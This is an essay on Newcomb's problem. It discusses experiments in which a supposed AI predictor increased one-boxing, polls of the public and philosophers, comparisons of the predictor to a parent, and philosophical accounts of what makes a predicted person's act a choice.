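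The researchers also asked participants to imagine waking up the next morning with no memory of their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to discover they had made. Someone who takes the $1,000 for the reasons causal decision theorists give should hope to find out that they refused it, since people who refuse it are almost certainly rich. But 56 of the 61 people who took the money in the second experiment preferred to learn that they had taken it. They may not have thought of their choice as evidence about the million, or they may not have believed the machine's track record.

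### Giving up a dollar because of an AI

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports the largest set of controlled experiments on Newcomb's problem. The researchers ran four online studies with 1,305 participants, three of them for real money, using smaller prizes than in the original problem. Box A always held $1. Participants read that box B held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both boxes. The researchers did not say how accurate the AI was.

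No AI actually predicted anything. In Study 1, for example, the program always acted as if it had predicted one-boxing, so everyone in the AI group who took both boxes received $4. The comparison groups had the same possible payoffs but read that a random wheel or generator had determined what was in box B.

Study 1 had 200 participants, and those in the AI group saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor. Study 2 had 601, and half of them interacted with the system before choosing. In the AI group, these participants had a conversation of eight exchanges with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, and ended by saying it knew what they would do next, without saying what. In the random group, they watched ten trial draws.

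| Study | What supposedly determined box B | Took only box B | Average estimate of its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random wheel | 26.0% | not asked |
| 1 | AI | 41.0% | not asked |
| 2 | Random generator | 15.3% | 50.4% |
| 2 | Random generator, after trial draws | 15.3% | 49.7% |
| 2 | AI | 45.0% | 62.1% |
| 2 | AI, after a conversation | 42.0% | 62.9% |

Across the two studies, mentioning an AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39, and the mention alone seems to have been enough to produce this effect. The conversation with the chatbot made no significant difference, although the researchers had designed it to make people feel that the chatbot understood them and could predict them.

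Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing reduced the AI groups' earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, depending on what the AI predicted. About 43% of these participants one-boxed, each giving up $1, so the average loss was about 43 cents. That is 10.7% of the $4 everyone could have had if the AI always predicted one-boxing, or 42.9% of the $1 everyone could have had if it always predicted two-boxing. One-boxing lost money only because the AI was a sham. If it had been a perfect predictor, one-boxers would have earned $3 and two-boxers $1.

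### Was 62% accuracy enough?

Naito and Shirado's explanation is that a supposed prediction by an AI moves people from causal to evidential reasoning. People who trust the AI treat their own choice as a sign of what is in box B, so they prefer to take only that box. We can use the payoffs to check whether they trusted the AI enough.

With *p* again standing for the predictor's accuracy, the expected values for someone who reasons evidentially are:

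- One-boxing: 3*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- Two-boxing: 1*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*

The two expected values are equal when 6*p* = 4, so one-boxing has the higher expected value only if the AI is right more than 66.7% of the time. This threshold is much higher than the 50.05% for Newcomb's original prizes because the certain dollar is a third of the possible prize instead of a thousandth.

Participants in Study 2 estimated, on average, that the AI would match their choice in about 62 of 100 attempts. At that accuracy, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14. A typical participant who reasoned evidentially should therefore have taken both boxes.

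Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between one-boxers' and two-boxers' estimates of the AI's accuracy, so a trusting minority hidden by the average probably doesn't explain the one-boxing. If 60% of participants thought that the AI was no better than chance and 40% thought it was right 80% of the time, the average would be 62%. The 40% would have a good evidential reason to take one box, and about that share of participants did. But one-boxers would then have given much higher estimates than two-boxers.

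They therefore add a second condition, internal coherence, which measures how closely people expect their final choice to match the choice they anticipate making. Someone might think the AI has correctly predicted the choice she was going to make, and still think that taking both boxes wouldn't change what she can infer from that about box B. This can explain why people who trusted the AI took both boxes, but not why people who trusted it less than 66.7% took one. Some people below that threshold probably did take one box, because otherwise two-boxers' average estimate would have had to be about 60% or lower, at least six points below the one-boxers' average.

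The researchers also compared mathematical models of the choices, and a mixture of causal and evidential reasoning fitted only slightly better than evidential reasoning alone, the next best model. The estimated share of evidential reasoning was 0.68 in the AI groups and 0.44 in the random groups. The estimated probability that the share was really higher in the AI groups was 82.6%, which the researchers acknowledge is below the usual 95% standard. There is strong evidence that an AI's supposed prediction increases one-boxing, but only weak evidence that it does so through evidential reasoning.

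Greene and colleagues cite Dilip Ninan's suggestion that people take one box because they think there is a small chance that their choice affects its contents. This explanation would face the same difficulty. With the original prizes, a one-in-a-thousand chance of securing $1 million is worth the $1,000 that a one-boxer gives up. With prizes of $3 and $1, the chance would have to be one in three, which is no longer small.

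Some participants' comments suggest other explanations. One expected the AI to predict a cautious choice and "did the opposite", taking only box B. This participant was trying to outwit the predictor, which is nearly the reverse of evidential reasoning. If the guess was correct, the participant would leave with nothing, because box B was empty whenever the AI had predicted two-boxing.

Other participants called taking both boxes the safe option, and people who liked taking risks were more likely to take only one. But neither option is safer in the usual sense, because each pays $3 more if box B is full than if it is empty. These participants may have compared a guaranteed $1 with a gamble on $3, and forgotten that two-boxers also get whatever is in box B. The same mistake could explain why between 15% and 26% of participants took one box even when the contents were random.

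People who knew more about AI were also more likely to take one box, so the effect probably isn't due to ignorance about the technology. Researchers measured beliefs about free will and determinism only after the choice, but they detected no relation between these beliefs and what people chose. This suggests that people didn't take one box because they believed everything was already settled.

### Job interviews and data coupons

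In Study 3, 303 people read three stories in which a company had made a final decision based on a prediction about them. In one, a company offers them a job only if it predicted they wouldn't interview elsewhere. After it has decided, another company they like equally well invites them to an interview. They can't lose the first job by going, so declining the interview is like taking one box. In another, their phone company has already given a discount only to customers it expected to use little data, and they can now claim a free coupon for mobile data. In the third, they choose whether to apply for one freelance task or two.

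Each participant read one story in which an AI made the prediction, one in which human experts or staff did, and one without a prediction. They chose the equivalent of one box in 26.7% of cases with an AI, 36.6% with a human predictor and 10.6% with no prediction. Human predictors can therefore affect people's choices too. Some participants who rejected the AI's authority wrote that they did not trust it or would prefer a person to decide.

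Their explanations also look like quasi-magical thinking. One person declined the interview because "I wouldn't want to jeopardize getting an offer" from the first company, which had already made its decision. Another wrote that "the AI will screen me out if I try to apply to both", although the screening was over. These people had either missed the statement that the decision was final or acted as if it were not. The study paid everyone the same whatever they chose, so mistakes did not reduce their pay.

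### Five rounds with the same predictor

The 201 participants in Study 4 made the choice five times and saw the AI's prediction and their winnings after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted one-boxing, and for the other half it always predicted two-boxing.

When the AI always predicted one-boxing, the proportion who took one box stayed about the same. These participants could have earned $4 in every round by taking both boxes, but about half still took one box and earned $3 in the last round. When the AI always predicted two-boxing, box B was always empty, and one-boxing fell to 30.6% by the last round.

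As a result, the AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, although it made the same predictions throughout. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and suggest that people who saw only the results might conclude that the AI was good at prediction. The participants' estimates of its accuracy stayed at about 58%, so they were not misled in this way.

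Learning can explain the rise in accuracy, even if no one felt bound by the prediction. The AI's forecast determined the payoffs, so people who kept finding box B empty learned to take the dollar in box A, which helped make the forecast true.

Naito and Shirado also stress that 30.6% is double the 15.3% who took one box with the random generator, even after the AI had repeatedly failed. But a forecast of two-boxing failed only when a participant took one box, so participants who always took both boxes saw it succeed every time, and many others saw a mixture of successes and failures. The persistent one-boxers are puzzling because they kept leaving the dollar behind even after they saw the AI get them wrong and earned nothing.

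### Philosophers and the public

Surveys reach many more people than experiments do, but most surveys don't control who answers or what respondents have read. According to Greene and colleagues, 483 of 652 readers (74%) who responded to Gardner's discussion of the problem in *Scientific American* preferred one box. Yost and Mebius's YouTube video for Veritasium, *The obvious problem that no one can agree on*, reports a *Guardian* poll of more than 31,000 people in which 53.5% chose one box and 46.5% chose both. In Veritasium's own poll of more than 24,000 viewers, two-thirds chose one box.

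Professional philosophers lean the other way. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 40% accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 31% towards one-boxing. The rest were undecided, held another view or did not know the problem well enough.

*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on LessWrong, compares several groups. In a survey of the forum's users, about 61% chose one box and 6.6% chose both, while most of the rest gave no answer or did not understand the question. The post considers whether these users were hedging, since the million is so much larger than the thousand that even someone who only half believes the argument for one-boxing might act on it. Hedging is unlikely to explain their answers, because a majority said they were at least 99% confident.

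The post also reports that theists tend to favour one-boxing. People who already believe in a God who knows the future may find it easier to take the predictor's record seriously, or to imagine that their choice explains the prediction. This explanation is speculative, and a survey correlation can't show that religious belief changes anyone's choice. Theists and atheists might also differ in which arguments they have read or how much philosophy they have studied.

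### The same choice for different reasons

Naito and Shirado write that predictions narrow "the futures they themselves regard as plausible", meaning that one-boxers consider only the two outcomes in which the AI is right. That may be true of some participants, but the studies measured choices, estimates of accuracy and general attitudes. They did not measure whether both options felt open to participants as they chose, or how much control participants felt they had.

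People who take one box can feel very differently about the choice. One participant, who assumed that the AI was highly accurate, wrote of having to "suppress my desire for security and commit fully to Box B". This sounds like an effort of will. Another one-boxer might feel that the AI had already made the decision.

Two-boxing is just as hard to interpret. Some participants in Naito and Shirado's studies who took both boxes said the decision was their own and the AI had not influenced it. But in Yost and Mebius's video, a two-boxer says of the million, "It was never in the room", which sounds more like resignation.

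The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave a third reason for two-boxing in a letter published in Gardner's column. He would take both boxes as "a vote, however futile, for free will", and he thought that anyone who took only the closed box showed they were willing to be a slave. But Asimov was a determinist and expected the closed box to be empty. Someone who knew only his choice could easily have concluded that he believed in free will.

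## Does it help to compare the predictor to a parent who rewards a child?

Asimov treated the predictor as a threat to his freedom. People who see no threat sometimes compare the predictor to a mother who knows her son well. She can tell what he will do, and may reward him for it, yet nobody concludes that he has no choice. But people use this comparison for three different situations, and what it can show depends on which one they mean.

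### Three parents

Suppose a mother wants her son Ben to tidy his room on Saturday. She might look at the room that evening and give him a present if it is tidy. Or she might predict on Friday whether he will tidy it, and buy a present only if she expects him to. Ben then gets the present on Saturday evening if she bought one, however the room looks. Or there might be no present, and she simply knows that he will tidy the room.

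| | Does tidying cause the reward? | Does a forecast come first? | Which claim can it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She inspects the room, then rewards him | Yes | No, there is no forecast | None of the three |
| She has already bought the present, or not | No | Yes | "There is no point in deliberating", and "My deciding makes no difference" as far as the room is concerned |
| She only knows what he will do | There is no reward | Yes | "My deciding makes no difference" |

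Ben's mother inspects the room before giving him the present, so his decision earns it. The comparison doesn't refute "My deciding makes no difference", because that complaint arises from the predictor having filled the closed box before the player chose. Someone who finds one-boxing natural because good behaviour earns rewards is treating the million as payment for a choice that the player had not yet made when the box was filled.

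A mother who only knows what her child will do is a better comparison than one who rewards him. Ben tidies his room because a friend is coming round and he doesn't want her to see the mess. His mother expects him to tidy because she knows this about him. If he hadn't cared, he would have left the room untidy, and his mother would have expected that instead.

The mother who has already bought the present is the closest to Newcomb's predictor. Ben's decision can't change what is in the cupboard, but it determines whether the room gets tidied. He also has something to think about, since he doesn't know whether there is a present. None of the three examples can answer the objection "I could not do otherwise", because a mother might be wrong about what Ben will do.

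### The present in the cupboard

Suppose the present is worth $100 to Ben and tidying costs him $5 worth of effort. Skipping the chore then corresponds to taking the second box, because it saves him $5 whatever is in the cupboard. If *p* is the probability that his mother's forecast is right, whichever he does, the expected values are:

- Tidying: 100*p* − 5
- Not tidying: 100(1 − *p*)

The two expected values are equal when 200*p* = 105, so tidying has the higher expected value if she is right more than 52.5% of the time. At 90% accuracy, tidying is worth $85 and not tidying is worth $10. If she is never wrong, they are worth $95 and $0. A causal decision theorist will still tell Ben to skip the chore and save the $5.

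Many parents could probably predict correctly more than 52.5% of the time, but a good overall record isn't enough. Neal requires the predictor to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both. To see why a condition like this matters, let *a* be the probability that Ben's mother expected him to tidy, given that he does, and *b* the probability that she expected him not to, given that he doesn't. Tidying is then worth 100*a* − 5 and not tidying is worth 100(1 − *b*), so tidying is worth more only if *a* + *b* is more than 1.05.

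A mother who always expects her son Ben to tidy, and so buys the present every week, is right 95% of the time if he tidies in 19 weeks out of 20. She is always right when he tidies (*a* = 1) and always wrong when he doesn't (*b* = 0), so *a* + *b* is only 1, and Ben does better by skipping the chore on either rule of choice. A parent who claims to be nearly always right about a child may have a record of this kind, in which case the child's behavior doesn't indicate what the parent expected.

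### A friend's mother and a professor's list

In one online discussion, a college student who favoured two boxes suspected that one-boxers imagine their decision changing what is in the closed box. To remove this temptation, the student replaced the superhuman predictor with the mother of a friend called Ann. She has two boxes on a kitchen table, one with $1,000 in it and the other with $1 billion or nothing. She has played the game with 100 of Ann's friends and been wrong about one. She makes her predictions by spying on the player's philosophy class and reading the player's essays. The student thought this version was clearer but posed the same problem, and reported that a friend who heard it switched from one box to two.

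A one-boxer objected that the chance of Ann's mother being wrong should be practically zero. The student asked why that mattered, and imagined a perfect predictor that, in a random 1% of games, fills the boxes as if it had predicted the opposite choice. To the player, this would be no different from a predictor that is wrong 1% of the time. The one-boxer calculated that at 99% accuracy, taking one box is worth $990,000,000 on average and taking both is worth $10,001,000. The one-boxer then agreed to take one box in the mother's game if she could predict choices in it that accurately.

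The one-boxer's better objection is to the mother's method rather than her mistakes. She learns from your essays what you would do against the famous superhuman predictor, and you might act differently in her kitchen. Neal makes it a condition of the problem that nothing the player knows should change the probability that the forecast is right, given the player's choice. But players know what they wrote in their essays. If yours defend one-boxing and the mother relies on them alone, the billion is in the box whatever you do now, and you should take both boxes under both decision theories.

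The student then offered a parallel from university. A professor who is a perfect or nearly perfect predictor announces before an exam that he has listed the people he expects to get fewer than half the questions right. He will add 100 points to the score of everyone on the list. The student thought it obvious that you should still try to answer correctly, but the one-boxer would deliberately get most of the questions wrong.

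The disagreement is the same as before, though the sacrifice is larger. Suppose you would score 80 if you tried and 40 if you threw the exam. With accuracy *p*, your expected score is 40 + 100*p* if you throw it and 80 + 100(1 − *p*) if you try, so throwing it has the higher expected score only above 70% accuracy. If the professor is perfect, you would get 140 by throwing it and 80 by trying, but trying still adds 40 points whatever is on the list.

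The parallel has two weaknesses. Students also try in exams out of pride or to find out how much they have learned, while Neal's version of the problem allows the player to care only about the money. Also, some people on the list will be there because they don't know the answers, and that, rather than the professor's forecast, is why they have no choice about failing.

The student also asked what to do if the professor posted the list, revealing the forecast. The one-boxer would try hard whether or not their name was on it. Another participant would fail on purpose even if their name was missing. If someone would try in either case, the forecast can be correct only if their name is missing, so an accurate professor has to leave them off.

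The student eventually left the discussion to learn more decision theory, still inclined to take both boxes unless there had been a chance to commit to one beforehand. Only the friend who reportedly switched seems to have changed sides because of the comparisons. These are anecdotes, and no controlled experiment seems to have tested whether replacing the predictor with a parent affects what people choose or whether they think they have a choice. The closest evidence is that some people give up a benefit when human experts have supposedly predicted their choice, as some do when the predictor is an AI. A direct test could describe a machine to some people and a mother to others, with the same accuracy and prizes, and ask about each of the three claims separately.

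### A very good guess

Religious writers are interested in the mother who merely knows what her child will choose, because they want to reconcile God's foreknowledge with free choice. In *Newcomb in "No Person Has Power Over His Spirit"*, a 2024 exchange on Rabbi Michael Abraham's website, a reader suggested that a parent who knows a child very well can make "a very good guess" about what the child will choose, and that God, with greater abilities, could do the same. The reader specified that the child really chooses and that nothing determines the choice in advance.

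Abraham answered that knowledge of a choice does contradict freedom, and that Newcomb's thought experiment proves it. A commenter then objected to the word "guess". A parent who is right 99% of the time knows how the child's choices are distributed, but can't be certain about any one of them. The commenter contrasted a ball, which always rolls to the lowest point, with a person, who will probably walk downhill but can climb. Anyone can also predict that a random person won't kill himself this year. By the commenter's figure, this prediction would be right 99.9994% of the time, but that doesn't mean the person is unable to.

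The commenter is right that a parent's guess can't support the reader's conclusion about God. The fixed-past argument applies only to a predictor who *cannot* be wrong, and any parent can be wrong, even one who guesses correctly 99.9994% of the time.

The reader also made a strong assumption by adding that nothing determines the child's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls free will in this strong sense libertarian. If Ben's choice is undetermined, his mother can't become infallible by learning more about what he is like on Friday. And if Todd is right that the real threat to freedom comes from the causes behind infallible foreknowledge, a mother who predicted Ben perfectly would be more alarming than one who predicted him very well, because her success would suggest that his choice had such causes.

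The comparison is still a good reply to the thought "My deciding makes no difference". A good guess about Ben depends on what he cares about and how he makes decisions, and it would be strange if those things stopped mattering once the guess became a certainty.

The reader also suggested that God's knowledge doesn't constrain people because, unlike Newcomb's player, they are unaware of it. Abraham replied that a prophet could tell them about it, and that many believers already think God knows what they will do. But believing that someone knows your choice is different from being told what it is. Ben may be sure that his mother expects him to make a particular choice without knowing which one.

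### Parents who change their minds

In a real family, Ben could influence his mother's forecast. He might be helpful all week, or promise on Thursday to tidy on Saturday, and she might buy the present because of it. She might also return the present when she sees the mess. Neal excludes both possibilities by having the predictor fill the boxes irrevocably and then giving the player plenty of time to think. He considers this crucial because earlier thinking could have influenced the prediction.

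We can add the same rules to Ben's story, but they make it less like family life. Most parents would find it odd to give a child a present for tidying when his bed is still untidy, so readers may keep imagining that the mother will withhold the present if Ben doesn't tidy. If they do, they will think Ben should tidy because it earns him the present, as it does when she inspects the room first.

Parents and children also play the same game many times. If Ben skips the chore this week, his mother may expect less of him next week. Skipping saves him $5 now, but if it lowers his chance of a $100 present next week by more than five percentage points, he can expect to lose more than he saves. He should then tidy according to causal decision theory too. Neal avoids this by assuming that players don't act with future rounds in mind, which probably means letting each person play only once. He also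 assumes that players don't care how much money the predictor has, but Ben may well care whether his mother wastes $100, and he probably wants to please her.

Another problem with the comparison is that Ben knows much of what his mother knows about him. Suppose she expects him to tidy this week if he tidied last week. He remembers whether he did, so he can work out what is in the cupboard, and he would learn nothing more by tidying now. For the case to resemble Newcomb's problem, his mother has to know something about him that he doesn't, such as how easily he gives in when she looks disappointed. Parents sometimes know such things about a ten-year-old, but the comparison becomes less convincing as the child grows up.

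### What people keep when they change the story

People who invent a comparison tend to keep whatever they already think is essential. The student who made up the story of Ann's mother thought the important point was that the boxes were already full, so the student kept that and dropped the predictor's near-perfect accuracy.

The one-boxer thought the link between the choice and the forecast was what mattered, and replied with a story about a thief with a time machine. If you hit him, he goes back a day and steals from you. You don't know yet whether he has robbed you, but if he has, it has already happened. The student agreed that it would be wise not to hit him, but only because the time machine lets the blow cause the theft. For the same reason, it would be wise to take one box if the predictor had a time machine. Each of them thought the other's story had changed the problem.

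Neal's own comparison favours two-boxing. He introduces an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem so that readers can apply their intuitions about causes in everyday decisions to the standard problem. The comparison may help people who haven't yet considered how causes matter here, but someone who already thinks that evidence should guide the choice can reject it for the same reason they reject the original argument.

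### When a reward feels like pressure

A parent who offers a reward usually wants the child to do something, but Newcomb's predictor need not care which boxes the player takes. The comparison may therefore add a second reason for feeling a loss of control, because the child may feel pressure from the parent's wishes even if the child feels nothing from being predictable.

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of how rewards affect motivation. One measure was free-choice motivation, or how much people continue with an activity when nobody requires it. Rewards for taking part reduced it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing a task by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. Rewards also reduced how interesting people said the activity was, but only by 0.15 for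 taking part and 0.17 for finishing. Praise and other positive feedback increased motivation.

These results fit the idea that a reward makes people feel controlled, but neither outcome measures that feeling directly. They also apply poorly to Ben's room, since a reward can only reduce an interest that someone already has, and few children enjoy tidying.

Assor, Roth and Deci (2004), in *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard*, asked more directly about feeling controlled. They studied parents who gave or withheld affection depending on what their children did. One of their studies asked 110 university students how far each parent's affection had depended on their behaviour in four areas. The students also rated how far they felt an inner compulsion to behave in that way, and how far they felt they did so by choice. One of the statements about compulsion was "Sometimes I feel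 that my need to study hard controls me". These are the correlations with each parent's conditional affection:

| Area | Mother, compulsion | Mother, choice | Father, compulsion | Father, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling emotions | 0.51 | −0.25 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Being helpful | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| Schoolwork | 0.15 | −0.26 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| Sport | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

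Students who remembered more conditional affection reported more compulsion in every area, although the correlation for mothers and schoolwork was not statistically significant. The link with choice was much less consistent, with only three of the eight correlations reaching significance. People may therefore feel driven without feeling that they have less choice, much as Luther could say "I can do no other" about a decision that was his own.

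Roth, Assor and colleagues (2009) wrote that, in the 2004 results, conditional regard "promoted" feelings of compulsion. That is too strong a claim for correlations based on childhood memories. Students who feel driven might remember their parents as more demanding than they were. And Assor and colleagues asked about affection, which matters more to a child than a present does.

A kinder parent might not remove the pressure entirely. *Conditional Regard in the Classroom* describes extra warmth for good behaviour as less harsh than withdrawing warmth for bad behaviour, but says that students are still expected to give up some autonomy in return for closeness. An observer also can't tell from behaviour alone how much pressure a child feels. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui*, an article about a Chinese text for teaching children morals, warns against treating visible obedience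 as a sign that a child has accepted a rule as their own. Ben's mother could correctly predict every week that he will tidy, whether he does it gladly or because he is afraid of losing her affection.

Someone who hears about the present in the cupboard and feels that Ben has little choice may therefore be reacting to what his mother wants from him. A better comparison would leave out her wishes as well as the reward. Suppose she knows that Ben will choose chocolate ice cream over vanilla and doesn't mind which he picks. If he still seems to have no choice, her wishes can't be the reason.

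## What has to be true for a predicted person still to be choosing?

Ben walks up to the counter, looks at the two tubs and asks for chocolate, as his mother knew he would. Most people would say that he chose it. If his mother could not possibly have been wrong, any of these facts might explain why he was still choosing:

- He acted for his own reasons.
- His deliberation made a difference to what he did.
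- He did not know which flavour he would pick until he decided.
- He would have picked vanilla if he had wanted to.
- The prediction depended on his choice, and his choice did not depend on the prediction.

Philosophers have found counterexamples to all five conditions, most of which survive only in a weaker form. Evans (2024), in *Architects of Our Own Experience*, separates two demands people make of a free choice. The person must have alternatives they can really take, and they must be the source of the act, meaning that nobody forces it and that it is connected in the right way to their decision. The fixed-past argument is meant to show that Ben has no alternatives, but even without them he could still be the source of what he does.

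### Acting for your own reasons

Ben picks chocolate because he likes it better, but people also choose when their reasons don't favour either option. In *Sceptical Deliberations*, Chevarie-Cossette (2020) gives the example of a dilemma in which the reasons on each side can't be compared. The person has finished weighing them and still has to decide. As the philosopher J. L. Austin put it, "decision is a matter for the commander" and not for the planning staff. To be choosing, then, a person only has to decide in the light of their reasons, even if those reasons don't settle the choice.

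The question is harder to answer when someone else controls how much each reason weighs. *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso, 2020) discusses a case that Yishai Cohen invented. Betty can press a left button, which gives her $1,000 towards her debts, or a right button, which gives the money to the charity Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to decide which button she will press. They will make her slightly more or less selfish while she deliberates, and this will determine her decision. Whichever button she presses, she will press it for a reason she already had.

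Cohen thinks that Betty can't rationally deliberate about the buttons. He compares her to Alex, who is watching billiards on television and can't deliberate about which ball to allow into the pocket, since he has no influence over the players. Caruso replies that Betty's own decision is one of the causes of her act, whereas Alex plays no part in causing the shot. Cohen anticipated this reply and found it ad hoc, but the difference is real. The ball would drop even if Alex switched off the television, but Betty's finger won't move until she decides.

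Betty may be choosing without being free. Incompatibilists use stories like hers in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* calls a manipulation argument. They argue that a manipulated person is not free or responsible, that a determined person is no different in any relevant respect, and that a determined person is therefore not free or responsible either. Caruso accepts this kind of argument about free will and moral responsibility but thinks Betty can still deliberate and decide. On his view, acting for reasons through a decision is enough for choosing, but deserving blame takes more. Betty's problem doesn't arise when a predictor only watches.

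### Would have, if he had wanted to

Compatibilists such as G. E. Moore tried to explain "he could have done otherwise" as meaning "he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to". Ben passes this test, but so do some people who have no choice.

A man might have such a severe phobia of dogs that he can't want to touch one. Nothing is holding his arm, so if he wanted to stroke the dog in front of him, he would. But because he can't want to, it would be odd to say that he could have stroked it. *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (Kapitan 1986) has a similar example of a compulsive truth-teller who knows that he can't choose to lie to his best friend and therefore never considers it. It doesn't help to add that the truth-teller would have chosen to lie if he had first chosen to make that choice, because we would then have to ask whether he could have made the earlier choice.

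A better test is whether the person would act differently given a good reason. If the shop assistant says she has just dropped a spoon of cleaning fluid into the chocolate, Ben will have vanilla. The man with the phobia will not touch the dog for $1,000, or even to free it from a fence. This difference remains even if somebody can predict both of them perfectly. Ben's mother would have predicted vanilla if she had foreseen the accident, while a prediction about the other man would have been the same whatever anyone offered him.

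An incompatibilist will point out that there was no accident, and that if Ben's choice was determined, he could not have asked for vanilla given everything that did happen. The improved test doesn't show otherwise, but it does separate Ben from someone with a phobia, a distinction people need even if every choice has sufficient causes.

### An agent with no alternative

The Principle of Alternative Possibilities holds that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have avoided it (*Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020). Harry Frankfurt challenged this principle in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (1969), arguing that something can prevent a person from doing otherwise yet play no part in bringing about what the person does.

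In a common version of Frankfurt's story, a man called Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain because he wants Jones to vote for the Democrats. If Jones shows any sign that he is about to vote for someone else, the chip will make him vote Democrat. Jones thinks it over and votes Democrat for his own reasons, so the chip does nothing. He could not have voted any other way, but he seems as responsible for his vote as he would have been without the chip. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* explains that readers can fill in how Jones makes his choice to fit their own view of freedom. Someone who thinks that freedom requires undetermined choices can suppose that Jones's choice was undetermined.

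One objection is that Jones still has a tiny alternative, since he could have shown the sign that would set off the chip. According to *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Frankfurt answers that showing the sign is not a morally significant act, since it comes before a decision and doesn't result from deliberation. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, objects that the story is inconsistent, because nothing could cause a person to perform an action that he cannot avoid performing. If the chip moved Jones's hand, we might doubt that *Jones* had voted. If he had not, then he would have had the alternative of not acting.

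Alvarez's objection is a bigger problem for Frankfurt's story than for one about a predictor, because Black needs a device that can produce a vote, while a predictor doesn't need the power to make Ruth do anything. An infallible predictor would also have forecast any sign she gave before deciding, so if the fixed-past argument is right, she doesn't have even a flicker of freedom. Either way, she makes up her mind without interference, just as Jones does.

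Jones's case also shows that two of the proposed conditions are too strong. He would not have voted differently even if he had had a good reason to, because the chip would have stopped him. His deliberation also made no difference in one sense, since the vote would have been the same if he had reached the opposite conclusion, but it did produce the vote. Jones and Ben each acted on a decision, and in both cases the thinking behind it was sensitive to reasons as long as nothing interfered.

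### Not knowing what you will do

Van Inwagen holds that anyone who deliberates between two acts shows that they believe both are possible. In a passage that Kapitan quotes, he concludes that a person who rejects free will has a theory which "he contradicts with every deliberate word and act". If van Inwagen is right, Ruth can't accept that she has no alternative and keep deliberating about the boxes without contradicting herself.

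Kapitan looked for a weaker belief that would be enough. He imagined a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. The hiker says that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, and that as far as he can tell nothing will cause him to take one of them. In Kapitan's analysis, an option seems open to a person who assumes that she would take it if, and only if, she chose to, and that nothing she believes settles whether she will take it.

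Kapitan shows why both are necessary with the example of Nadia, who is buying ice cream. Chocolate gives her a rash and she dislikes the taste. She would eat it if she chose to, but she is sure that these facts will cause her not to choose it, so she doesn't deliberate about it. Kapitan then supposes that she believes an astrologer who has told her it is already determined that she won't choose a particular one of the 32 remaining flavours. She has no idea which one it is. On van Inwagen's view, she can't consistently deliberate among all 32. Kapitan thinks she obviously should, because she is hungry, likes some flavours more than others, and will get a good one only by thinking about it.

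He thinks the same is true if she believes that her choice of one flavour, whichever it is, is already determined. This is different from believing that her choice of lemon is determined. Likewise, someone can lack the belief that her choice is determined without believing that it is *un*determined. Ruth's position in front of the boxes resembles Nadia's, because Ruth knows that the predictor has ruled out one of her options but not which one.

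Nadia and Ruth both have epistemic openness, but another of van Inwagen's cases shows that deliberation requires more than that. A man in a room with two doors believes that one is locked, but he doesn't know which. Either door might, for all he knows, be the one he will leave by. He can deliberate about which handle to try, as Dana Nelkin observes, but apparently not about which door to leave by.

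Derk Pereboom therefore combines two conditions, which Caruso adopts. To deliberate rationally between two acts, a person must be uncertain whether she will do each one, and must not believe that anything she treats as settled rules either out. She must also believe that if she judged one of them best, she would normally do it as a result. The man in the room doesn't believe this, because one of the doors won't open however good his reasons for using it. Ruth can believe it about taking both boxes and about taking one. Caruso adds that he once spent a morning deciding what to wear while believing that causes beyond his control determined the decision. His opponents can accept that he did this but argue that he was being inconsistent.

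Chevarie-Cossette gives a strong argument that they are right, at least about people who believe they never have real alternatives. In his example, Beau knows that one of two films is no longer showing, but not which, so he can't sensibly decide to see either. Skye, who believes she never has alternatives, is deciding between a run and a swim, so she believes that one of them is impossible for her. If she decides to run, her position is "I can't run or I can't swim, I don't know which, but I shall run". Chevarie-Cossette thinks this is a bad plan for the same reason Beau's would be. Decisions are meant to let us plan and coordinate, and nobody can rely on a plan that may well be impossible.

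Nadia passes his test if the astrologer has ruled out only one of the 32 flavours, because he allows that someone with a hundred options can decide rationally when one is blocked. She probably fails if 31 are blocked, and Ruth probably fails if she thinks one of her two options is blocked. *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) also concludes that Pereboom hasn't explained why deliberation is irrational in some cases and acceptable in others.

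But the film is missing from the programme whatever Beau decides, whereas if Skye is unable to run, it is only because she is not going to decide to. So once she has decided to run, she has good evidence that she can. Chevarie-Cossette accepts that Skye is more rational than Beau, but says there is a gap between her decision and her new belief that she can run. Such a gap can be long. She might decide to visit her mother in a fortnight and suspect for a week that she won't go. This is a difficulty for long-term plans, but hardly for Ruth, who can take the box as soon as she has decided. It also doesn't affect someone who believes in determinism but thinks, as compatibilists do, that people can still do otherwise.

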